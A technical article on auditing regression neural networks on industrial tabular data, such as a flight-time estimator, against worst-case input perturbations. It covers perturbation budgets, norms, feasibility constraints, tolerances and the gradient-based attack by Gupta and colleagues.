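# Adversarial robustness testing of regression models on industrial tabular data

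## Industrial regression models and what a robustness audit asks of them

Adversarial robustness testing searches for small changes to a model's inputs that make its output badly wrong. Researchers developed it mostly on image classifiers, where changing a few pixels can change the predicted label. A regression model predicts a number, so the test looks for the small input change that moves the prediction furthest from the true value.

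Industry uses regression models to estimate quantities quickly, such as the duration of a flight, the hourly output of a power plant or the remaining life of a bearing. Some of these models replace physics calculations. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues at Airbus, 2024) describes neural networks that now routinely replace slow engineering simulations and that developers are preparing for safety-critical use.

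Many of these models take tabular data, in which each row describes one case and each column one attribute. Some columns hold measurements in different units, some hold categories, and some depend on others. For example, a flight's distance cannot be shorter than the straight line between its two airports. Pixels have none of these complications, which is one reason methods built for images need changes to work on tables.

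### The flight-time estimator

The main published case comes from Thales, a French aerospace and defence company, and the engineering school CentraleSupélec. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that estimates a flight's time en route, from take-off to landing. (The paper expands the abbreviation ETE as an arrival time, but it stands for "estimated time en route".) One input is an initial estimate of that time, so the model refines an existing figure. The table lists all fourteen inputs, with invented values and units to show what one row might look like for a flight from Paris to Rome.

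| Input | Kind | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | continuous | 800 km/h |
| Flight distance | continuous | 1,100 km |
| Departure delay | continuous | 12 min |
| Initial estimate of time en route | continuous | 105 min |
| Latitude, longitude, altitude of origin | continuous (three) | 49.0°, 2.5°, 119 m |
| Latitude, longitude, altitude of destination | continuous (three) | 41.8°, 12.3°, 5 m |
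| Departure and arrival time slots | categorical (two, 7 slots each) | slot 3, slot 4 |
| Aircraft category | categorical (6 classes) | class 2 |
| Airline | categorical (19 classes) | airline 11 |

Here x is this row, T(x) is the model's estimate and y is the true value. The clean error is the distance between T(x) and y when the inputs are unperturbed. If the model predicts 108 minutes and the flight takes 110, the clean error is 2 minutes.

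The model is a neural network made of layers of simple units, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In every layer but the last, the units replace negative results with zero. Categories have to be converted to numbers first, usually by one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own column holding a 1 or a 0. This would turn the four categorical inputs here into 39 columns. Gupta and colleagues rescaled the inputs to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that values in kilometres and degrees became comparable.

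Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the data to bring the estimates closer to the recorded values. The Thales team trained on 2,219,097 rows and kept 739,639 for validation and 739,891 for testing. After training, the weights stay fixed, and T is a mathematical function with far too many terms to read.

It has a gradient like any other such function: the list of partial derivatives that give, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input alone changes. For a model with several outputs the list becomes a table, the Jacobian, J. Suppose that at the Paris–Rome row the derivative for distance is 0.08 minutes per kilometre. Adding 5 km then raises the estimate by about 0.4 minutes. For a small change e to the whole row, the effects of the separate inputs add up:

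T(x + e) ≈ T(x) + J(x)e

The approximation holds only near x. Software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, with the same procedure used to adjust the weights during training.

### Perturbations, and who should look for them

A perturbation is a change e added to a row x, so that the model T receives x + e. It is adversarial when someone has chosen it, among all changes of a permitted size, to make the output as wrong as possible. A robustness audit searches for such perturbations to a trained model's inputs, with limits and pass criteria fixed beforehand. The perturbation budget δ caps the size of e, and the tolerance τ is the largest output error that the surrounding system can handle safely. For a given row with target value y, the audit tests whether any e within δ makes the attacked error, |T(x + e) − y|, larger than τ.

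The difficulty of that search depends on what the searcher knows about the model. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, defines white-box access as full knowledge of a model's architecture, parameters and training data, and calls it the worst-case scenario. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Of the 61 attacks in the review, 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and 6 fall in between. This balance is sensible for research on intruders, who seldom have access to the model's weights.

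A model's owner has full access to it and can run gradient methods as well as every black-box method, so there is no reason to limit the audit to black-box tests. Those tests show only how the model fares against a less informed attacker. They can also take much longer. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports about two minutes on a graphics processor for each black-box attack. At that rate, the Thales test set would occupy one processor for nearly three years. A flight-time estimator would run faster, because the models in that paper have thousands of outputs, but a gradient takes only a single pass per row. Gupta and colleagues offer their white-box attack as a support for engineers who design safety-critical models.

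### Why a number cannot simply flip

If a small perturbation flips a correct label in a classifier that sorts flights into "late" and "on time", the classifier has failed, and no further definition of failure is needed. The flight-time estimator has no equivalent criterion, because some changes in its estimate are correct. For example, its estimate changes by 0.4 minutes when the distance grows by 5 km, as it should, because an aircraft at 800 km/h needs nearly 0.4 minutes to fly 5 km.

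The central argument of *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) is that in regression, any change in the input should be expected to change the output somewhat. The provable defences of the time relied on a classifier's prediction staying the same under small perturbations, and Nguyen and Raff saw no obvious way to adapt them to regression. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, described the problem as the lack of a "natural margin" in regression tasks. The field has still not settled on a definition of an adversarial example for regression. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that no formal definition exists, and takes the adversarial example to be the nearby point that changes the output most. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) instead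 counts a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the output by at least a set amount, θ.

A robustness audit needs to both maximise the deviation and compare it with a threshold. Maximising the deviation guides the search, but even an excellent model has some largest deviation, so a threshold is needed to decide whether the model passes or fails.

The success rate of an attack on a regression model can't be interpreted without that threshold, as the results of Roy and colleagues show. They attacked four neural-network models of a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. Each model predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points from 102 inputs, and the error is the relative error over all those points. The attacker could change one input, within physical bounds. With failure set at a 10% error, the search succeeded on 87 to 100% of test cases, depending on the model.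 With the same models and the same limits on the attacker, it succeeded on 52 to 71% at a 20% threshold, 9 to 25% at 30%, and none at 40%.

An auditor also has to choose what to compare the attacked prediction with. The output shift, |T(x + e) − T(x)|, compares it with the model's original prediction, while the attacked error compares it with the true value y. Gupta and colleagues prefer the true value where they have it, because their method should still work on a model that is not very accurate. Using the true value assumes that the perturbation leaves y unchanged, which Nguyen and Raff admit in a footnote is not strictly correct. The assumption is sound if e is a recording error, since a mistyped distance does not lengthen the flight. If e is a real change in the world, such as a longer route, then y changes too, and part of the apparent error is the model responding properly. An auditor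 should decide which kind of change e represents before reading any result.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers normally judge a regression model by its clean error, the average error on unmodified test rows. The attacked error is measured at the worst input within the budget around each row, and it can be high even when the clean error is low. Clean errors could not show which of the four heat-exchanger models was weak, because all four were between 1.3% and 1.5%. When Roy and colleagues allowed three changed inputs and set the failure threshold at 30%, their search succeeded on 94.5% of cases for one model and 13.1% for another.

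Ordinary test error and worst-case error can also diverge during training. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, trained a network to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower on a public data set of 392 cars. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass over the training data, the median squared error on test cars rose from 0.595 to 0.681, about 14%. When each input could move by up to a tenth of its range, the worst-case error rose from 1.313 to 3.042 over the same period. The data set is small and the later figures varied a good deal between random splits, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. The gap was also smaller when all the predictors were included.

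Their explanation applies beyond the experiment. Recorded values contain noise, and a model that fits every training row almost exactly has to bend sharply to fit the noise too. Its predictions between rows may still be right on average, but a small change to the input in the wrong direction lands on one of the resulting spikes. Peng and Yang prove that no estimator of this kind can reach the best possible worst-case error, except against extremely small perturbations, and that more data can increase the error because more rows mean more spikes. In one simulation, going from 80 to 300 training points raised the error under attack from 1.233 to 2.246 for a method that fits the data exactly, but lowered it from 0.191 to 0.121 for a smoother method. The size of a training set is therefore not evidence of robustness, and whether this problem affects the flight-time estimator depends on how closely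 it fits its 2.2 million rows.

### Accident and intent

A row can contain wrong values because a sensor fails, drifts out of calibration or picks up noise, which is a safety problem, or because someone has tampered with the data, which is a security problem. The word "adversarial" suggests only the security problem. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) takes the safety view and treats the perturbation as a fault that the model should tolerate. It points out that fault tolerance was the original motivation for using neural networks in safety-critical settings. On the security side, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos warn in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) that manipulated sensor readings can cause enormous physical damage if undetected. Roy and colleagues likewise assume an intruder who has already gained access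 to the readings on their way to the model.

The search is the same in both cases, but its result should be interpreted differently. An intruder who knows the model will choose the worst perturbation. Random noise is unlikely to produce it, and random perturbations as large as the successful attacks almost never succeeded against the heat-exchanger models. For noise alone, the worst case therefore shows what is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Drift is harder to interpret because a miscalibrated sensor errs in the same direction on every row until someone notices, and that direction may happen to be a harmful one.

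### How little research there is

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025, followed citations, and kept 53 papers that introduce attacks on tabular models. Of the 61 attacks in those papers, 58 address classification. The other three are the Thales attack, a 2023 method that adapts an iterative image attack to regression, and a 2020 method that handles both classification and regression. All three are white-box and use gradients.

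The count probably misses some work. The database search required the phrase "tabular data", so a paper that calls its inputs sensor readings or time series could have been missed, and the review excluded papers mainly about defences, such as Nguyen and Raff's. Still, the ratio of 58 to 3 would remain lopsided even with a fair number of omissions.

The reviewers suggest, but do not test, three possible reasons for the imbalance: regression data sets are scarce, adversarial threats are rarer in regression, and classification is simpler to study. The scarcity of data has some independent support. *TabularBench* (2024), a robustness benchmark for tabular models, covers only binary classification because its developers found no public data sets with domain constraints (rules about which rows can occur) for other tasks. The rarity of threats may well explain why security researchers stayed away,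 but it should not reassure safety engineers, because sensors drift whether or not anyone is attacking them. Classification is simpler to study because a changed label counts as a failure, so the researcher does not have to choose an error tolerance. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that classification attacks could in theory be adapted to regression by changing the objective, but the theory and evaluation methods needed to do this are missing.

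Little had changed by late 2026. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduced AURORA, an open-source tool that runs five attacks on a tabular model, penalises unrealistic rows and produces a robustness score. It handles only classification, and its measures count correct labels, changed labels and labels forced to a chosen target. An auditor of a regression model could borrow the idea of the penalty but would have to replace the scoring. The Thales attack is closer to what such an auditor needs, but the 2025 review lists no public code for it. Gupta and colleagues also tested the attack on open data sets, but the flight records are not among them.

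## Setting the allowed input changes and the acceptable output error

Before running any attack, an auditor has to set limits on how far the inputs may move and how wrong the output may become. Both limits belong in a written specification, because changing either after seeing the results could turn a failure into a pass. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful template. Developers record a model's intended use, its operating domain (the range of conditions in which it is meant to work), the test scenarios and, ideally, acceptance thresholds chosen in advance. When Windmann and colleagues tried the form on a model that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation, most of the effort went into structuring the data and scenarios at the start.

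The card leaves out adversarial attacks. Windmann and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations rarely occur in practice, and they prefer realistic scenarios such as injected sensor faults. The objection is fair when an audit copies its limits on input changes from another paper. It is weaker when the limits come from errors that the system's own sensors and records can contain, because every row in the search could then occur, even if rarely. The specification should therefore start with what could cause the inputs to change.

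### The cause and the columns it can reach

An inaccurate sensor adds a small error to each reading, usually within limits that its maker publishes. Drift affects neighbouring rows almost equally, so the auditor should look for one e to add to every row in a period rather than a separate e for each row. A faulty entry usually alters a single column, sometimes by a lot. For example, a clerk who types 1,010 instead of 1,100 understates the length of a flight by 90 km. An intruder can alter any column that passes through the compromised system, by as much as later checks allow.

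These causes affect different columns of the flight-time estimator. Airport coordinates and altitudes presumably come from a reference table and don't drift. Speed, distance, departure delay and the initial estimate change from flight to flight and are more likely to contain errors. Letting the attack change every column is easier, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests attacks on network-intrusion data, does this but lists it as a limitation. It also acknowledges that its largest budget, half a standard deviation, may be unrealistic for some columns.

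For sensor faults, testers can choose from the ten failure modes in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), which include constant bias, drift, a wrong scale factor, sporadic outliers, clipped readings and a sensor stuck at one value. The paper studies models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as tyre temperature, from a short window of other sensors' readings. Only one sensor fails at a time, with a severity between 0 and 1. At full severity, a bias equals three standard deviations of the sensor's readings, which engineers conventionally treat as anomalous.

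Some of these faults do not fit a single limit on the size of e. When a sensor sticks, its error is the gap between the stuck value and the true one, and this gap differs from row to row. An auditor can test that case separately by replacing the whole column with a constant.

### Measuring the size of a change

Gupta and colleagues allow every perturbation e that satisfies

‖Σ^(-1/2) e‖_p ≤ δ

Here Σ is the scaling matrix, δ is the perturbation budget, and p determines how length is measured. In the simplest case, Σ has the variance of each input on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying e by Σ^(-1/2) then divides each input's change by that input's standard deviation, which removes the units. If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 7.5 °C, a change of 0.75 °C has a scaled size of 0.1, so δ = 0.1 lets the attack change the reading by at most 0.75 °C. For the same thermometer,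 the constant bias in Brandt and colleagues' catalogue would range from about 1.1 °C at the lowest severity to 22.5 °C at the highest.

With p = 1, the budget limits the sum of the absolute scaled changes. With p = 2, it limits the square root of the sum of their squares. With p = ∞, it limits each input separately, so all of them can change by the full budget at once. The table shows the effect of each choice for a model with four inputs, one of them the thermometer, when δ = 0.1.

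| p | What δ limits | Thermometer moves alone | All four inputs move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summed change | 0.75 °C | 0.025 each (0.19 °C) |
| 2 | overall length | 0.75 °C | 0.05 each (0.38 °C) |
| ∞ | each input separately | 0.75 °C | 0.1 each (0.75 °C) |

The same δ therefore defines a different set for each p. At a corner of the p = ∞ set, all four inputs have moved by 0.1, so the change has a Euclidean length of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, twice what p = 2 allows. This length grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is 0.32 for the ten continuous inputs of the flight-time estimator and 0.7 for all 49 columns after one-hot encoding.

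In the published flight results, the attack by Gupta and colleagues at δ = 0.1 raised the same model's mean error to 2.0 times its clean value with p = 1, 2.3 times with p = 2 and 3.4 times with p = ∞. For the same δ, p = ∞ allows a larger set of input changes than p = 1 or p = 2.

The cause of the input changes should determine the choice of p. Sensor inaccuracy suits p = ∞, because each instrument has its own error limit and several can be off at once. If the errors are random, independent and roughly normal, p = 2 is a better fit, because all scaled changes of the same length are then equally likely and the sensors are unlikely to all reach their limits at once. A physical cause is harder to find for p = 1, though it could represent an intruder with limited total effort.

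Faulty entries fit none of the three, so the natural limit for them is the number of columns that may change, with a separate range for each. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, favour this count for tables because it reflects how feasible and costly a manipulation is. They add that p = 2 and p = ∞ are meaningful only when all inputs are numeric and share a scale.

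Scaling by variance puts the input changes on a common scale, but that scale is questionable for an audit of sensor faults, because how much a quantity varies in the data has little to do with how accurately it is measured. The same thermometer would be allowed a larger error outdoors, where temperatures vary more, than in a cellar. If the distances in the flight data had a standard deviation of 600 km, δ = 0.1 would allow an error of 60 km, far more than a flight planner would normally make.

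Σ can be any symmetric positive definite matrix, so it doesn't have to contain variances. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, weight each column by its importance or by expert knowledge of what an attacker can alter. An auditor can do the same with error limits by putting the square of each sensor's limit on the diagonal of Σ. With p = ∞, δ = 1 then allows every sensor to be wrong by up to its stated limit, and δ = 2 allows twice that error.

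### Inputs that vary together

A diagonal Σ ignores correlations between inputs. The definition also permits a full covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of inputs varies together. With p = 2, the scaled size of e is then the Mahalanobis distance, √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e). This distance is small for changes that follow the usual pattern in the data and large for changes that go against it.

Distance and the initial estimate of time en route are clearly correlated because longer flights take more time. Suppose both are scaled to a variance of one, their correlation is 0.98, and δ = 0.1. The table gives the largest allowed change, measured in standard deviations.

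| Change | Diagonal Σ | Full covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | 0.071 each | 0.099 each |
| One rises, the other falls equally | 0.071 each | 0.010 each |
| Distance changes alone | 0.100 | 0.020 |

The full matrix gives a sensible set when e is a real change in the world, such as an aircraft taking a longer route, which raises both columns. A faulty record, however, breaks the usual relation between columns, so the full matrix nearly rules it out. An audit for independent sensor faults should therefore use a diagonal Σ. The full matrix is better for modelling an intruder who wants the altered row to look normal.

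Experiments by Erdemir and colleagues give some support to that last use. They trained classifiers for malware, credit risk and spam on perturbed rows, then tested them against attacks from other studies. Training with weighted or covariance-based sets protected the models better than training with a uniform set of the same average size. For Windows malware, experts already knew which columns the attacks could alter, so training with perturbations to only those columns served as the best case. A set built from the covariance of harmless files came closest to that best case at all but one perturbation size. The experiments covered only deliberate evasion of classifiers, so they offer no evidence about faults or regression.

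A full covariance matrix also has no inverse here, because the seven one-hot columns for a time slot always add up to 1. Σ^(-1/2) therefore does not exist. Covariance also captures only linear relationships, whereas the distance between two airports is a nonlinear function of their coordinates.

### Rows that could occur

A perturbation within the budget can still produce a row that nobody would ever see. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the rules for feasible rows into three groups:

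- Mutability constraints name the columns that must stay fixed, such as a date of birth.
- Structural constraints cover data types, value ranges and encodings. An age must be a whole number within a sensible range, and a one-hot group must contain exactly one 1.
- Inter-feature dependencies tie columns together, as when a total must equal the sum of its parts.

Of the 53 studies in their review, 33 enforce some mutability constraint, 38 a structural one and 28 a dependency between columns, but only 13 address all three. The review marks the flight-time study as not considering feasibility at all. That is a little harsh, because Gupta and colleagues kept the flight categories fixed with a mask that leaves chosen inputs unchanged. The average output shift was practically the same with and without the mask, so in this case fixing the categories would barely weaken an auditor's test.

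The mask does not deal with dependencies between columns, and the flight data have many. In the Paris–Rome row, the coordinates put the airports about 1,100 km apart. If the attack lowers the distance by 60 km and leaves the coordinates alone, the row describes a flight shorter than the shortest path between its airports. Moving the coordinates creates an origin or destination where there is no airport. The six coordinate and altitude columns look continuous but behave more like categories, since only combinations that belong to real airports are valid. The initial estimate presumably depends on distance and speed.

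When one column comes from a formula, the auditor can perturb its inputs and recalculate the column. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which must change whenever height or weight does. When no formula is known, they train a regression model to predict the dependent column from the others. This works only if the dependencies are not circular.

Whether the search should include an inconsistent row again depends on the cause of e. If e is a real change, the row must be consistent, because the real values are consistent with each other. If e is a recording error, inconsistency is expected, and the auditor needs to know whether anything would stop the row before it reached the model. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud-detection models, points out that systems can often reject invalid records before the model processes them. If the flight-planning system compares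 distance with coordinates, the search should leave out the rows it would reject. Without such a check, the row with 60 km missing is a legitimate test case.

Dyrmishi and colleagues list two further criteria. Semantic preservation means that the perturbation doesn't change the meaning of the row, which in regression means that the true value y stays the same. Plausibility means that the row looks realistic to someone who knows the field. Only 6 of the 53 studies consider semantic preservation and only 11 consider plausibility, and researchers disagree about whether either is necessary. According to the review, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that an attack is a real threat whenever the attacker can achieve their aim with a feasible row, even if the correct answer has also changed. That is reasonable for fraud, but an audit of prediction error still has to account for any change in y.

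*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to assess the plausibility of an attacked row: how far it has moved (proximity), how many columns have changed (sparsity), how far it lies from the usual distribution (deviation), and whether the change falls on columns that normally vary little (sensitivity). The paper tests only classifiers, but none of these measures requires the output to be a label.

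### How AURORA penalises implausible rows

AURORA, the open-source tool by Silva and colleagues, combines such measurements into a penalty. It adds the scaled distance moved by the numeric columns to the number of changed entries in the one-hot columns, where swapping one category for another changes two entries. It then compares the total with a threshold, which is 2 for each categorical column plus the absolute medians of the numeric columns. A row within the threshold counts in full towards the attack's success rate. Beyond the threshold, a row's weight falls steadily to one tenth at twice the threshold and then towards zero. Rows beyond the threshold also receive extra distance for each invalid category.

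The effect can be large. An unconstrained attack on a network-intrusion classifier changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it used category entries as high as 247,739 where only 0 and 1 are valid. The adjustment reduced the rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that repaired the categories changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the adjustment did not change this figure.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that discounting impossible rows after the attack can also make a model look safer than it is. When they tested the classifier with unconstrained attacks, it scored 73 out of 100 in the worst case, which AURORA grades as "robust". With attacks suited to tables, it scored 13, or "not robust". The unconstrained attacks had mostly produced impossible rows, so discounting those rows left hardly any failures. An auditor should build the constraints into the search instead of applying them only to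 its results.

An auditor who adapted this penalty from classification to the flight-time estimator would need a different threshold. If the numeric columns have a mean of zero, their medians are usually close to zero too, so nearly all of the threshold would come from the four categorical columns, which contribute 8. A numeric column could then move by eight standard deviations without a penalty. AURORA also does not yet handle dependencies between columns, so the Paris–Rome flight with 60 km missing would count in full. For an audit with a fixed tolerance, it is simpler and stricter to include a row in the search if it could reach the model and exclude it otherwise.

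### How much output error is acceptable

The tolerance τ has to come from the system that uses the output. Research papers rarely give one. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one study that measured success by a practical consequence, the money a bank lost. Gupta and colleagues mention earlier work on driving models that sets an acceptable error range, but they don't set one for flight times.

Brandt and colleagues define a robust model as one whose output stays within a given tolerance when its inputs are disturbed. For their worst-case measure, however, they look for the severity at which the model becomes no better than always predicting the average of the training data. This threshold works for comparing models across nine data sets with different units, and every model they tested reached it under at least one fault. It is too lenient for a safety limit, because a flight-time estimate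 can be much more accurate than the training average and still be dangerously wrong.

To derive τ, the auditor starts with the decision that uses the output and works backwards. Suppose an airport assigns landing slots from the estimated flight times. It can handle an aircraft that lands up to 6 minutes before its predicted time or 10 minutes after it, and uncertainty about the moment of take-off uses up 2 minutes on either side. This leaves 4 minutes for early landings and 8 for late ones. An aircraft lands early when the model has overestimated the flight time, so the limits are

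−8 ≤ T(x + e) − y ≤ 4

If the Paris–Rome flight takes 110 minutes, an estimate of 103 minutes under attack passes, but an estimate of 115 fails even though its error is smaller (5 minutes rather than 7). A single τ for both directions would have to be 4 minutes to be safe, and the model would then fail for harmless underestimates.

The consequences of overestimating and underestimating often differ more in maintenance. A bearing may fail in service if the model overestimates its remaining life, whereas an underestimate leads someone to replace it too early. The limits may also depend on the value itself, since an error of 30 hours matters much more when 40 hours remain than when 2,000 do. If several decisions use the same output, the strictest limit in each direction applies.

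The auditor should check that the tolerance and the budget are compatible. At 800 km/h, an extra 60 km takes 4.5 minutes to fly. If the distance column is 60 km too high, a model that responds correctly to distance will overestimate the flight time by about that much, which exceeds the 4-minute limit. Under a variance-based budget of δ = 0.1, even an excellent model could therefore fail, unless it could detect the error from other columns. That failure might still justify adding an input check, but it would be weak evidence about the model's quality. The auditor should also check the errors on clean data, because a row that exceeds the tolerance without any perturbation indicates an accuracy problem.

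Finally, the specification needs a limit on the exceedance rate, the share of test rows whose error under attack is larger than the tolerance. The limit should be zero if one excessive error could cause an accident, but a small share may be acceptable if a controller can correct the error with little extra work.

### A completed specification

The specification below applies these choices to the flight-time estimator, using invented values, and covers ordinary inaccuracies in the planning data. In the Paris–Rome row, the attack could raise the distance to 1,110 km and lower the speed to 790 km/h, which would add 1.8 minutes to the initial estimate. A model whose output also rose by 1.8 minutes would stay within the tolerance if its clean error were small, so a good model can pass the test.

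| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Flight-time estimator, version 3.2, with fixed weights |
| Use of the output | Assigning landing slots; not for fuel planning |
| Operating domain | Scheduled flights of 300 to 4,000 km between airports in the reference table |
| Cause | Inaccurate planning data, with independent errors on each flight |
| Columns that may change | Speed, distance, departure delay |
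| Column to recalculate | Initial estimate, adjusted for the new distance and speed |
| Fixed columns | Airport coordinates and altitudes, time slots, aircraft category, airline |
| Scaling matrix Σ | Diagonal, with entries (10 km/h)², (10 km)² and (2 min)² |
| Norm and budget | p = ∞, δ = 1 |
| Excluded rows | Speeds outside 400–950 km/h; distances more than 1% below the direct distance (the planning system rejects both) |
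| True value y | Recorded flight time, which the perturbation does not affect |
| Tolerance τ | 4 minutes for overestimates, 8 minutes for underestimates |
| Test rows | 20,000 flights chosen at random from data not used in training |
| Pass criterion | Exceedance rate of at most 0.1%, with clean failures also reported separately |
| Not covered | Wrong airport, mistyped values, data feeds stuck at one value, tampering |

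## Finding the worst input change from the model's gradient

This kind of audit grew out of the attack that Gupta and colleagues published in 2021. It uses the model's gradient at each row to calculate the worst change within the specification's limits directly, then runs the model on the changed row. For a model with one output, this takes one gradient and two extra predictions per row, so even the whole Thales test set is manageable.

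### The exact problem

For a row x with true value y, the attack should find the perturbation e that solves

maximise ‖T(x + e) − y‖_q subject to ‖Σ^(-1/2) e‖_p ≤ δ

The perturbation e must lie in the set defined in the specification. The number q selects the norm that measures the output error, as p does for the input perturbation. If a model has several outputs, q = 1 adds up their absolute errors, q = 2 takes the Euclidean length of the error vector and q = ∞ takes the largest absolute error. With a single output, all of these equal |T(x + e) − y|. A worst perturbation always exists because the output changes continuously with the inputs and the set is closed and bounded, but there may be more than one.

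Finding the worst input change exactly is hard. The flight-time estimator uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For networks of such units, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that just checking whether the output stays within a limit is coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer and one output. This means that no known method is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof covers any input set that has some volume, so a smaller δ does not remove the difficulty in principle.

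The search is difficult because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and can have many pieces. Each piece covers a region of the input space where the gradient is constant. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the number of regions that grows as the layer width raised to the power (hidden layers × inputs). It also shows that, under a standard assumption, no general method does much better than checking the regions one by one. One of the networks in the 2021 study estimates the age of abalone, a shellfish, from seven continuous measurements and a category. It has four hidden layers of 256 units, so with the category fixed the limit is 256²⁸, or about 10⁶⁷.

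Exact methods can work on small networks because only a small fraction of these regions lie within the budget around any one row. These methods are still too slow for hundreds of thousands of rows, so Gupta and colleagues solve a simpler problem.

### Replacing the model with its tangent

The simplification rests on two approximations. The first is the familiar one that replaces the model near x with its tangent:

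T(x + e) ≈ T(x) + J(x)e

The second assumes that the model is accurate on the unperturbed row, so that y ≈ T(x). Subtracting y from both sides then leaves

T(x + e) − y ≈ J(x)e

The next step removes the units and the budget from the constraint. If e = δΣ^(1/2)e′, then Σ^(-1/2)e = δe′, and the constraint becomes ‖e′‖_p ≤ 1. The problem is now

maximise ‖J(x)Σ^(1/2)e′‖_q subject to ‖e′‖_p ≤ 1

The paper prints "minimize" here, which must be an error for "maximise". The minimum is zero, which is reached by changing nothing, so an attack coded from the formula as printed would leave every row unchanged. The same error appears in the paper's description of an optional refinement.

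The maximum is a matrix norm of M = J(x)Σ^(1/2). It measures the most that M can stretch any vector:

‖M‖_{p,q} = max ‖Mz‖_q / ‖z‖_p over all nonzero z

Multiplying this norm by δ gives the predicted worst output shift. When Σ is diagonal, each entry of M is a derivative multiplied by the scale of its input. In the Paris–Rome row, the derivative for distance is 0.08 minutes per kilometre and its scale in the specification is 10 km, so the entry is 0.8 minutes.

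### The worst direction for a single output

When the model has one output, M is a single row, the scaled gradient g. The predicted shift is the sum δ(g₁e′₁ + g₂e′₂ + …), and for a given g, the best way to divide the budget among the inputs depends only on p.

With p = 2, the sum is largest when e′ points in the same direction as g. With p = ∞, every input moves by its full limit in whichever direction raises the output. With p = 1, the whole allowed change should go to the input whose entry in g is largest in absolute value, since changing any other input by the same amount adds less to the sum.

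Suppose a model has three inputs, the scaled gradient at some row is (3, −4, 0), and δ = 0.1.

| p | Scaled change | Predicted output shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5 |
| ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7 |
| 1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |

For p = 2, the length of g is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8, 0). Multiplying this by δ gives the change in the table. The third input does not change because it has no effect on the output near this row. Multiplying each scaled change by the scale of its input gives the change in the original units.

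A single formula covers every p above 1. With r = p/(p − 1), the worst change is

e′ᵢ = sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(r−1) / ‖g‖_r^(r−1)

and the predicted shift is δ‖g‖_r. The case p = ∞ corresponds to r = 1.

### Choosing the sign

If e is a solution to the simplified problem, so is −e, because the tangent rises in one direction as fast as it falls in the other. But if the model already has some error at x, one of the two is usually more harmful. Gupta and colleagues therefore run the real model on both x + e and x − e and keep the one whose output is further from y.

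Suppose the model in the example already overestimates by 0.2. With p = 2, adding e raises the output by 0.5, so the error becomes 0.7. Subtracting e lowers the output by 0.5, so the model underestimates by 0.3. An attack that always subtracted e would therefore find less than half of the worst-case error here.

This step also corrects for the assumption that y ≈ T(x). For a linear model with a single output, the largest possible error is the clean error plus the largest shift. The perturbation that produces it is always e or −e, however inaccurate the model is, so the assumption does no harm in this case. It does matter with several outputs, because the direction that produces the largest error can depend on which outputs are already wrong and by how much.

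The second step needs a change when the tolerance differs between overestimates and underestimates. The flight-time specification allows overestimates of up to 4 minutes and underestimates of up to 8. If one sign gives an underestimate of 7 minutes and the other an overestimate of 5, the paper's rule keeps only the underestimate, so the row passes even though the overestimate exceeds its limit. When the limits differ, an auditor should keep both results and check each against its own limit.

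### Models with several outputs

Gupta and colleagues list exact solutions of the simplified problem for six combinations of p and q. To illustrate them, suppose the example model has a second output, such as taxiing time, measured in the same unit as the first, and its scaled gradient is (1, 2, 2). The rows of M are then (3, −4, 0) and (1, 2, 2).

| p | q | Where the worst change comes from | Predicted shift at δ = 0.1 |
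|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Column with the largest sum of absolute entries | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | Column with the greatest length | 0.45 |
| 1 | ∞ | Column with the largest single entry | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 | Direction that M stretches most (its leading singular vector) | 0.51 |
| 2 | ∞ | Row with the greatest length | 0.50 |
| ∞ | ∞ | Signs of the row with the largest sum of absolute entries | 0.70 |

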